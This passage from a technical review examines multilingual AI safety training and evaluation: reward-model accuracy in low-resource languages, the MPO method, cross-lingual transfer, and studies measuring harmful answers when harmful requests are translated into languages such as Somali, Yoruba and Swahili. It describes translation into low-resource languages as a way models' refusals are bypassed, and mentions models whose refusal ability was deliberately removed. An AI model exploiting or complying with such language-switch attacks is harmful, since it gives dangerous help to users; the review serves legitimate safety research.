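3. They trained the fine-tuned model against that reward model for 1,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned version.

To test each model, the researchers translated a set of harmful English prompts into every language and translated the answers back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into harmful, harmless (the model recognised the harm and refused) and irrelevant. The harmful-answer rate in this study is the number of harmful answers divided by the total number of harmful and harmless answers, so irrelevant answers are not counted.

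The reward model scored the better answer higher in 63.3% of pairs in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. Contrast Instruction, a technique meant to strengthen the reward model, raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%. The table shows how the policies behaved.

| Model | Harmful-answer rate, high-resource | Harmful-answer rate, low-resource | Relevant answers, high-resource | Relevant answers, low-resource |
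|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's official chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The paper also reports each method's reduction from the base model, but its high-resource reductions (23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points) are all 3.0 points too large. They match the results of subtracting from the low-resource baseline of 80.4. The correct reductions are 20.0, 11.4 and 41.8 points.

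Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model and raised its harmful-answer rate by 8.6 points in the high-resource languages and 7.4 points in the low-resource ones. In English the rate went from 52% to 63%, and in Urdu from 68% to 80%. The final rate was still lower than the base model's, by 11.4 points in the high-resource languages and 2.4 points in the low-resource ones. That difference between the groups was already present before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that the reward model works in high-resource languages but performs at chance in low-resource ones.

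The gap between the two groups was 3.0 points in the base model, 13.2 after fine-tuning and 12.0 after reinforcement learning. Most of it therefore appeared during fine-tuning, which used no reward model, and it stayed almost unchanged during reinforcement learning, which did use one. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can be useless in low-resource languages, but poor evidence that this made the policy behave worse there.

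It is unclear why reinforcement learning made the model worse even in English. The researchers attribute this to the reward model, which was only 63.3% accurate and could have done more harm if its wrong preferences came with larger score differences than its right ones. But the run was also short, used small batches, and may have had other problems. Results for a policy trained with the slightly better reward model might have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers give none. They also report the reward model's accuracy only as an average for each group of languages, so readers can't check whether the policy did worst in the same languages as the reward model.

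### What else could explain the gap

Most of the answers were irrelevant. After reinforcement learning, only 10% of the answers in Hausa were relevant, so the 78% harmful-answer rate in Hausa was measured on a tenth of the prompts. Multiplying each language's relevance rate by its harmful-answer rate gives the share of all harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. In the low-resource languages, this share was about 20% for the base model, 20% after fine-tuning, 18% after reinforcement learning and 21% for the official chat model. In the high-resource languages, it was 25%, 22%, 22% and 32%. Training barely changed this share in the low-resource languages, and the chat model gave harmful answers more often in the high-resource ones because its answers were relevant for far more of the prompts.

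Fine-tuning on English alone cut the harmful-answer rate in English from 86% to 43%, but the average rate across low-resource languages rose from 80.4% to 81.6%. Fine-tuning on Kamba alone left the rate in Kamba at 75%, compared with 74% before. That run used no scorer, so something other than a bad reward must have caused the failure.

The paper's explanation is that LLaMA-2's first stage of training included too little text in these languages. To test this, the researchers applied the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 further trained on multilingual text. The low-resource rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2%, which the paper presents as support. But the high-resource rate also fell, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap did not change. This comparison therefore provides little evidence for the explanation. The explanation may still be right, since ALMA's extra training may have included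 very little Hausa or Kamba.

Poor translation is another possible explanation. If NLLB produced garbled Kamba, the harmful and the ethical answers in the training data may have looked much alike, and neither the policy nor the reward model could have learned much from them. NLLB also translated the test prompts into Kamba and the answers into English for GPT-4 to grade. The paper lists translation noise among its limitations, along with the lack of human evaluation, for which the researchers had no budget. The 49.4% may therefore reflect the quality of the translated pairs as much as the quality of the reward model.

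### From one experiment to a general claim

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) build a much broader claim on this result in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that reward models reach only 49–50% accuracy in low-resource languages, and that this makes safety training after the first stage "structurally ineffective". They want developers to build safety into the first stage of training instead, with affected communities helping to define what counts as harm.

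The claim is not limited to reward models of a particular size or age. Its range of 49–50% matches the 49.4% and 49.9% in *The Language Barrier*, which come from two versions of a reward model built on a seven-billion-parameter model, with machine-translated data in five languages. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies, found only 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages, and say they ran no new experiments. Their review is broad, but the evidence for this claim appears to be very narrow.

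Other results also cast doubt on the claim. In the translated RewardBench tests described earlier, conventional reward models scored lower outside English but stayed well above chance even in their weakest languages. The comparison is imperfect because none of those languages is as poorly resourced as Kamba. *The Language Barrier* itself provides a better counterexample. In the low-resource languages, Meta's chat model, which had safety training, had a harmful-answer rate 23.4 points below the base model's. This is a little over half the reduction in the high-resource languages, but still substantial. Meta didn't disclose which languages its safety data covered, so the reduction may have carried over from English.

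The position paper's citations are also worth checking. The paper opens by claiming that GPT-5 will generate ethnic slurs in Javanese but refuses in English, and cites *The Language Barrier*, which tested GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 and contains no such example. A later passage attributes similar behaviour to GPT-4, with the same citation. Reward models may well perform no better than chance in many languages with very little text. To find out, researchers would need to test reward models built on current multilingual models, using pairs that speakers of each language have checked.

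### The implicit reward gap

Other researchers have tried to avoid the scorer altogether. *MPO* (short for multilingual reward gap optimization) uses the policy's own behaviour in English as the training signal for other languages. The method relies on the implicit reward gap, which measures how strongly a policy prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

RG = (1/|y_s|) · log π(y_s | x) − (1/|y_u|) · log π(y_u | x)

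Here x is a harmful question, y_s a safe answer, y_u an unsafe answer, and |y| the number of tokens in an answer. Each half is the average log probability that the policy gives to the tokens of one answer. A gap of 1.58 means that the policy gives a typical token of the safe answer e^1.58, or about 4.9, times the probability of a typical token of the unsafe one. A gap of 0.04 means that the two probabilities are almost equal.

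The researchers translated 100 harmful questions with answers into five languages and measured the gap in three open models. They then asked the models the questions and counted every reply that was not a meaningful refusal. They call this the attack success rate, but "non-refusal rate" describes it better because it includes irrelevant replies.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: gap | Non-refusals | Gemma 2 9B: gap | Non-refusals | Qwen2.5 7B: gap | Non-refusals |
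|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

Within each model, languages with a smaller gap generally have more non-refusals, and for Gemma the two rankings match exactly. The relationship is looser across models. Llama has a smaller gap in Chinese than Gemma has in Bengali, but a slightly lower non-refusal rate.

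A small gap may also reflect a model's poor knowledge of the language. A model that knows little Swahili will probably assign similar likelihoods to any two Swahili texts, and it will also tend to give irrelevant replies, which count as non-refusals. Such replies probably account for most of Qwen's 98% in Swahili, since the researchers report that the model often produced text unrelated to the prompt. The relationship between the gap and safety also depends on the formula. With the version from direct preference optimisation, which doesn't average over tokens and compares the policy with its base model, Llama's gap was larger in Bengali (32.2) than in English (27.0). The researchers attribute this to the difference in length between answers and the lack of a suitable reference model. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers offered them after the formula had failed to match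 the safety results.

### Training other languages to match English

The training method takes the gap in the dominant language, usually English, as a target for the others:

1. Put 100 harmful English questions to the model and keep its refusals as the safe answers. The unsafe answers come from an existing dataset.
2. Translate the questions and both answers into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili with Google Translate. With the English originals, this makes 700 pairs.
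3. Measure the English gap for each question with a frozen copy of the model.
4. Adjust the model so that its gap for the translated pair approaches the English gap, by minimising (β · RG_translated − RG_English)².
5. Add a penalty for changes in the model's internal representation of the English question, so that English doesn't deteriorate.

Suppose β is 1, as it was for Llama, and a question has a gap of 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. The loss is (0.04 − 1.58)², or about 2.37. Training makes the Bengali refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely until the Bengali gap reaches 1.58, where the loss is zero. A gap above 1.58 increases the loss again. For Gemma and Qwen, the researchers set β to 1.5, so the gaps in the other languages had to reach only two-thirds of the gap in the dominant language.

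The method uses no reward model or harm classifier that could misjudge Bengali answers. It needs only a translator and a record of which answer in each pair is the refusal. The table shows non-refusal rates on AdvBench-X, a translated set of harmful instructions. DPO is direct preference optimisation on the same 700 pairs.

| Language | Llama before | Llama, DPO | Llama, MPO | Gemma before | Gemma, MPO | Qwen before | Qwen, MPO |
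|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Chinese | 12.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 17.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Korean | 19.2% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Bengali | 40.1% | 8.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 57.6% | 30.3% |
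| Swahili | 48.6% | 18.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 99.0% | 85.0% |

Llama improved most, and its non-refusal rate in Swahili fell from 48.6% to 5.4%. This is evidence against the idea that training after the first stage can't work in low-resource languages, although Bengali and Swahili have much more text than Kamba. Qwen improved far less in Swahili, probably because its Swahili is so weak. It scored 2.4 out of 10 for following ordinary instructions in Swahili before training and 2.3 after. The Qwen column also uses Chinese as the source of the target. With English as the source, 97.5% of its Swahili replies were still non-refusals.

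Ordinary preference training on translated pairs is less dependable. On MultiJail, a second test that native speakers translated, DPO cut Llama's non-refusals in Bengali from 49.5% to 22.9% but barely changed them in Swahili, from 37.8% to 37.1%. MPO cut them to 12.4% in Bengali and 10.8% in Swahili. Two of the nine other methods the researchers tried made Llama worse on average across the test's six languages. They suspect that noise in the translations causes such failures.

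General ability hardly changed. Llama's average score for following instructions in seven languages went from 5.17 to 5.25 out of 10, so it had not learned to refuse everything. But the refusal was the better answer in every training pair, and none of the tests contained harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a rise in over-refusal could have gone unnoticed.

### Changing only the size of the target

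The most informative runs in *MPO* test the method itself. They keep the Llama model and the type of training data but replace the English gap with another language's gap or a fixed number. The table orders these runs by the size of the target and gives their average non-refusal rates on MultiJail across English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili.

| Target for the gap | Average non-refusal rate |
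|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% |
| Bengali gap (average about 0.04) | 58.2% |
| Swahili gap (average about 0.05) | 44.5% |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 56.9% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 21.2% |
| Arabic gap (average about 0.60) | 17.0% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 7.2% |
| Fixed at 1.58 | 5.1% |
| English gap (average 1.58) | 6.0% |
| Fixed at 2.0 | 2.1% |

Training with a target below about 0.5 made the model less safe than it was at the start. With the Bengali gap as the target, non-refusals in English rose from 14.6% to 35.6%, despite the penalty meant to protect English. With a fixed target of 0.1, non-refusals in Swahili rose from 37.8% to 85.1%, although the target was higher than Llama's original gap in Swahili. A likely reason is that the languages share parameters, so lowering the gaps in Chinese, Korean and Arabic towards 0.1 also made the model less safe in Swahili.

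The refusal counted as the better answer in every run. If the signal were a scorer, its accuracy would have been 100% throughout, and only the size of its score differences would have changed. This is the best training evidence that a scorer can rank answers correctly and still train a model badly, as the worked model illustrated earlier. However, the result is partly built into the method, because its objective directly specifies how large the gap should be, whereas a reward model only influences it. These runs also don't show what happens when a scorer scores the wrong answer higher in Bengali.

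The researchers conclude that the English gap, measured question by question, is a better signal than a fixed number, and say that a fixed target of 1.58 "yields only limited improvements". Their own figures don't support this. The fixed target gave a slightly lower non-refusal rate than the English gap (5.1% against 6.0%), with almost the same instruction-following score (5.17 against 5.25). Most of the benefit seems to come from the target's average size, and measuring the gap for each question may add little. Larger targets were safer still but did more harm to general ability, with the instruction-following score falling to 4.47 at a target of 2.0.

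Small changes to the method could also undo the benefit. Without averaging over tokens, Llama's non-refusal rate ended at 45.1%, worse than with no training. With a standard drift penalty instead of the penalty on English representations, it ended at 42.1%. The researchers also compared MPO with three existing methods for transferring skills from English to other languages. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own outputs in well-resourced languages, lowered the average non-refusal rate to 12.4%. A method that aligns the model's internal representations of different languages raised the average to 49.8% and the rate in Chinese from 20.3% to 61.0%.

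### When English training carries over

English-only safety training did not improve safety in the low-resource languages in *The Language Barrier*, but other experiments have found strong transfer. If training in English were enough, developers could leave low-resource languages out of the reward, and a scorer's errors in Hausa wouldn't matter.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six base models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They gave the models the openings of sentences in 17 languages, sampled 25 short continuations for each, and measured how often at least one of the 25 was toxic according to Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. This rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The larger models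 improved less, probably because the researchers updated under 2% of their parameters. The training also made the models' text somewhat less fluent.

Li and colleagues also looked for the reason inside mGPT and found 36 of its 196,608 neurons that respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. Suppressing these neurons directly cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and the English training had suppressed the same neurons. Transfer was weakest in languages such as Hindi, Korean and Czech, whose representations in the model are less similar to those of English. The researchers measured this similarity by testing how often they could use the model's internal representation of a sentence to find its English translation. Across languages, the accuracy of this matching correlated with the reduction in toxicity (r = 0.73). The test needs only a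 few hundred translated sentences, so a developer could run it before training to estimate how well the effects of training on English data will transfer to other languages.

This result conflicts with *The Language Barrier* less than it seems to. Toxicity in a short continuation depends largely on word choice, so a model can reduce it by avoiding certain words, but it has to understand a harmful request to refuse it. Li and colleagues also tested no low-resource languages, because their automatic scorer, Perspective API, doesn't support them.

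### Twelve European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that could no longer refuse requests. Others had removed this ability by deleting the direction in the models' internal activations that triggers refusals. The researchers restored it with DPO on a new dataset, RefusEU, which has 2,889 training pairs in each of twelve European languages. The preferred answer in every pair is a refusal. The table shows the share of 1,400 harmful prompts in each language that received harmful answers. The researchers count Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

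| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| All twelve languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough and that the balanced mixture of all twelve languages was best at both sizes. The table supports this for the 70B model, whose rate after English-only training was still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. But for the 8B model, the balanced mixture had the highest average rate over all twelve languages (3.5%), and English-only training did better (2.5%). The balanced mixture also has twelve times as many pairs as the English one,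 so the comparison can't separate the effect of more languages from that of more data.

The 8B model's good result with English data may be misleading, because after that training the model replied in the language of the question much less often. The rate dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe but may be of little use to the person who asked. The 70B model kept answering in the right language, so its weaker transfer may be more realistic.

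The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Training on Latvian gave a harmful-answer rate of 8.1% in Latvian, 33.0% in Polish and 35.0% in English. Training on English gave 0.9% in English and 6.2% in Latvian, so English data worked better for Latvian than Latvian data did. English data also worked better for Lithuanian, while Czech and Slovenian data worked better for their own languages. Transfer from English to smaller languages was generally much stronger than transfer in the other direction.

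Every model in this experiment could refuse before that ability was removed, and restoring it may be easier than teaching it for the first time. The results may therefore overstate how well safety training transfers to a language in which a model never learned to refuse. Even Latvian has far more digital text than Hausa or Igbo.

Krasnodębska and colleagues used the same two harm classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, to select the training pairs and to grade the trained models. GPT-4o-mini decided the grade when the two disagreed. If both classifiers miss certain kinds of harm in Latvian, the training data would contain few good examples of that harm, and the final grading would miss it too. A human audit of 1,200 pairs found that every preferred answer was a valid refusal. This is reassuring about the preferred half of the training data, but it doesn't show how accurate the classifiers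 were on the trained models' answers.

### A multilingual classifier as the reward

The Qwen Team's hybrid reward, described earlier, comes closest to the arrangement that the worked model assumes. But the team published only overall safety and refusal rates for the resulting model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, so the published results don't show whether the policy ended up less safe in the languages where the classifier is weaker.

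The reward is capped at −10 for a harmful answer that the classifier catches and at −5 for a refusal. If a harmful answer that it misses earns a helpfulness score of h, and the classifier catches a share t of harmful answers, then a harmful answer earns more than a refusal on average whenever t is below (h + 5) / (h + 10). With a made-up h of 3, the threshold is 62%. In the African-language conversations of *UbuntuGuard*, the team's classifier appears to have caught at most 36% of violations. At that rate, the reward would favour the harmful answer, which would earn −1.7 on average against −5 for a refusal. The real catch rate may be higher, because that test didn't use the classifier's own categories of harm. A safe reply that helps in some other way could also earn more than a harmful answer or a refusal.

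No published experiment appears to change only a scorer's accuracy in one language. In *The Language Barrier*, the reward model's accuracy differed between languages, but so did the model's knowledge of each language and the quality of the translations. The runs with different targets in *MPO* held more constant, but they varied the size of the signal, not its correctness.

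## Harmful answers from trained models, by language

Most published evidence on safety across languages comes from tests in which researchers send harmful requests to a finished model in several languages and count the harmful answers. These counts measure what users can get out of the model, but they are a poor guide to how it was trained, because none of the researchers observed the scorer that the developer used.

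A high harmful-answer rate in one language has at least four possible explanations:

- Scorer error in training. The scorer missed harmful answers in that language, so the reward favoured them.
- Too little safety data. The training set had few harmful requests in that language, so the model had little chance to learn to refuse them there.
- Weak comprehension. The model doesn't recognise the request as harmful, or can't write a refusal. It should then also do badly on harmless questions in the language.
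- Mistranslated tests. The translated prompt no longer asks what the English one asked. The gap should then come from particular prompts and shrink with better translations.

Tests of a finished model can't separate a bad scorer from a shortage of safety data. Either would produce a model that understands the request, refuses it in English and answers it fluently in the other language. The tests can give evidence for or against two other possible causes, weak comprehension and bad translation. *The Language Barrier* measured each stage of training and found that most of its gap appeared before a scorer was used.

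Gaikwad writes that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach reported a 79% jailbreak rate for GPT-4 in low-resource languages. In 2024, Deng and colleagues also reported that harmful answers were more likely in such languages. Both results are out of date because developers have since replaced those models several times.

### Somali, and the problem of unclear answers

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, had verified the translations. Each model answered each request once, under an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each answer as a refusal, harmful, or unclear, meaning garbled, off-topic or in an unrelated language. No English answer was unclear.

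| Model | English: refused | English: harmful | Somali: refused | Somali: harmful | Somali: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% | 7% | 12% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 4% | 25% | 4% | 71% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 17% | 5% | 4% | 91% |

All four models refused much less often in Somali than in English, but only Llama and Gemma gave more harmful answers in Somali, and Aya gave fewer. Across the four models, 21 of 400 English answers (5%) and 30 of 400 Somali answers (7.5%) were harmful. The Somali rate is 24% if unclear answers are left out, and 76% if every answer that isn't a refusal counts as harmful.

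Even the count of 30 harmful answers overstates the danger. Dahir reread them and found that only nine were in coherent Somali, all from Gemma. The rest were short assertions, technical text in a mixture of languages, or broken and repetitive Somali.

A control with 50 harmless Somali questions supports weak comprehension as the main cause in three of the models. Only 6% of Llama's answers were on topic, 22% of Aya's and none of Qwen's. Gemma, the model that wrote fluent harmful answers, was on topic in 62%. Its rise from 0% to 10% is the Somali result that best fits a scorer error or a shortage of Somali safety data. But Gemma helped with only 32% of the harmless questions, so poor comprehension may have contributed there too.

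The judge's labels matched Dahir's on all 74 answers in a spot-check, but Dahir could see the judge's labels and only six of the answers were harmful. The test is therefore better evidence that the judge can distinguish refusals from garbled text than that it can recognise harm in Somali.

### One model at 9% and 83%

Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to the same Llama model in English and five other languages. The English requests drew no unsafe answers. The other five languages drew 35 in 375, or 9.3%:

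| Language | Unsafe answers to 75 requests |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Bengali | 8 |
| Swahili | 8 |

The 375 requests are the same 75 translated five times, so the pooled significance test (p = 0.0013) treats them as more independent than they are. The difference is still probably not due to chance. Tagalog had five unsafe answers and English had none. If a request were equally likely to get an unsafe answer in either language, all five would be in Tagalog about 3% of the time, and the equivalent probabilities for the other languages are lower. Two-thirds of the unsafe answers came from the 25 requests in HarmBench's "contextual" set, which come with a passage of background text.

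The size of the gap is much less certain. The requests were machine-translated, and the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers, with no check by native speakers. In *AfriGuard*'s tests, the Llama Guard models missed most of the harm in African languages, so the true rates of harmful answers in Yoruba and Swahili could well be higher.

Gaikwad left out another 25 requests about copyrighted text because they measured ability instead of safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so it would have looked safer in Yoruba. Gaikwad suggests that the fall from 79% for GPT-4 to about 9% reflects two more years of multilingual safety training. That is possible, but the two figures come from different models and tests.

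Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and two other models on 572 harmful prompts in 14 languages. They translated the answers back into English and used WildGuard to decide whether each one refused or complied. These are the compliance rates in eight of the languages:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
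|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

For Llama in Yoruba, this gives 83%, compared with 9% in Gaikwad's test. The studies used different prompts and translators, but the main reason for the difference is probably how each counts unusable answers. When the only choices are "refuses" and "complies", garbled answers are likely to be labeled "complies", while a harm classifier labels them safe. Under the same two rules, Llama's Somali answers would score 93% and 12%. Neither Yoruba figure is a reliable estimate of how often Llama gives usable harmful help.

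The amount of text alone doesn't explain the results for Japanese and Korean either. All three models did worse in them than in Thai and Arabic, and Japanese is in the best-resourced class of Joshi and colleagues' scheme. A scorer that handles Japanese badly would produce this pattern, and the judge in the Singapore-led joint test missed half of the unacceptable Japanese answers. But the developers of these three models may have used a different scorer, or had little Japanese safety data.

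### When English is the weakest language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general rule that safety declines outside English. The study tested 16 closed models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in each family, on the 315 harmful prompts of MultiJail in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Each model ran at up to four levels of output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers on a five-point scale.

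Averaged over the ten languages, harmful-answer rates were 2.3–4.4% for Claude, 2.9–3.0% for DeepSeek, 4.2–6.6% for GPT, 3.5–11.8% for Gemini and 5.3–28.1% for Grok. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave harmful answers most often in English, namely all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok's rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali.

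Many of the 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, including DeepSeek's four, which are all one model. Counting each model once gives 6 of 16, still more than a third. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, though eight Grok configurations dropped out of the group and eight GPT ones joined it. The reversal is common, but which models show it depends partly on the test.

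### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A harmful-answer rate mixes several causes, so Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of results. Here the pupils are models and the questions are harmful prompts, and the method works in four steps:

1. Model robustness (θ) is higher for models that answer more prompts safely. A second term, δ, allows each model to be stronger or weaker in a particular language.
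2. Prompt difficulty (β) is higher for prompts that more models fail in English.
3. Language difficulty (γ) is how much harder prompts are in a given language overall.
4. The gap specific to prompt and language (τ) is whatever difficulty remains, when one prompt is much harder in one language than the other parts predict.

The probability of a safe answer is σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α is 1, a model has θ = 1 and a prompt has β = −1. In English, the model answers safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. If γ is 0.3 and δ is −0.2 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If the prompt also has a τ of 2, the probability falls to 38%.

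The answers alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 0.5 to γ and subtracting 0.5 from every τ in a language would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 anchor prompts that behaved most similarly across languages, held their τ close to zero, and assumed that most other gaps are small too. In simulations, this method worked well when the gaps were balanced in both directions, but it picked worse anchors than random choice when half of the prompts were harder in the other language. The division between γ and τ is therefore partly an assumption, but the main finding doesn't depend on English being the reference. With each of the other nine languages as the reference instead, 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English.

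If one developer's scorer missed harm in Swahili, that developer's models should have a negative δ there. If every developer's scorer had the same weakness, γ would be higher instead. But a shortage of Swahili safety data or the models' poor Swahili could have the same effects, so the method can't identify a bad scorer.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well language and other facts predict whether an answer is safe, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the language alone scored 0.53, from the model alone 0.70, and from both 0.71. Predictions from the prompt and language scored 0.89, and the full method scored 0.94. For these models and languages, faults that affect all of one model's answers in one language, as a scorer's errors might, seem small compared with the differences between prompts.

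### Explanations for the English reversal

A model could look safe in Bengali because it understands the language poorly, so Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for Grok answers that showed it had not understood the language. It found them in 4.0% of the Javanese answers, 1.8% of the Swahili ones and under 1% of the Bengali ones. Excluding these answers changed the rates of harmful answers by less than a point, and English stayed six to ten points above the three low-resource languages. The check would miss an answer that responds fluently to a misread question. Still, these rates of failed comprehension are far below the 71–91% of Somali answers that were unclear from three of Dahir's models, so weak comprehension probably explains little of Grok's result.

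The reversal is also evidence against missed harm as the general cause. If Grok's scorer had passed harmful Bengali answers more often than English ones, Grok should have been less safe in Bengali. Too little Bengali safety data should have had the same effect. A scorer with too many false alarms outside English would fit, because in the worked model false alarms raise the refusal rate for harmful requests as well as harmless ones. MultiJail can't test this, because its prompts are all meant to be harmful. However, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, and a model that refused those more often in Bengali would look safer there.

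Zhang and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism. They suggest that developers may set different targets for helpfulness and safety, which would explain why models in the same family show similar patterns.

They found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so mistranslation is a minor cause overall, though it did produce some of the most extreme gaps. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming one up, and only 43% of the answers counted as safe. Some of the answers counted as unsafe may have been harmless advice on that question. Native speakers judged 40 of 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66.

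But they rated only Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Javanese and Swahili had the largest shares of prompts that were harder than the overall language effect predicted (44% and 34%, against 17–27% in the other seven languages), and for those two the study relied on automatic measures of translation quality. In the low-resource languages, models also more often refused a prompt on one attempt and complied on another. Tests with one answer per prompt, such as Dahir's, will miss some of this inconsistency.

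### Safe answers that are failures to understand

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten models that could fetch a web page before answering. The 296 harmful requests were written in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and each included a web address. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then refuse to help. The pages contained relevant material, so the harmful-answer rates are higher than those for plain questions and shouldn't be compared with them.

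The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages, and every model's average was higher outside English. Fetches can be counted without a judge, so grading errors can't explain this increase. It also doesn't seem to come from the models fetching more in general. In four closed models, harmless requests led to a fetch about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo, while the share for harmful requests rose from 39.1% to 73.3%. Mistranslation explains little of the increase. When the researchers kept only the translations that passed their strictest check, the average increase in Igbo fell from 27.5 points to 23.

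After a fetch, the harmful-answer rate rose for some models and fell for others. The denominator is the number of answers that followed a fetch and received a usable label.

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Two open models, 27–31 billion parameters | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
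| Four closed models | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

On these figures, the smallest models are safer in Lao than in English. To find out why, Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarise each request's goal in English. The small models managed this for 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0–48.4% in the four lower-resource languages. The harmful-answer rate was about the same as in English when the models understood a request in one of these languages (71.0% against 67.9%), and ten points lower when they didn't (53.7% against 63.8%). These figures leave out requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

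An automated audit of the non-harmful answers supports this finding. In the small models, genuine refusals made up 70.1% of these answers in English, 43.6% in Swahili, 27.3% in Igbo and 23.3% in Lao. Most of the rest were generic, confused or incoherent. In the closed models, refusals were the largest group in every language, though their share fell to 65.6% in Igbo. Nobody checked the audit's labels by hand, and native speakers checked the harm labels only in English, Chinese and Hindi.

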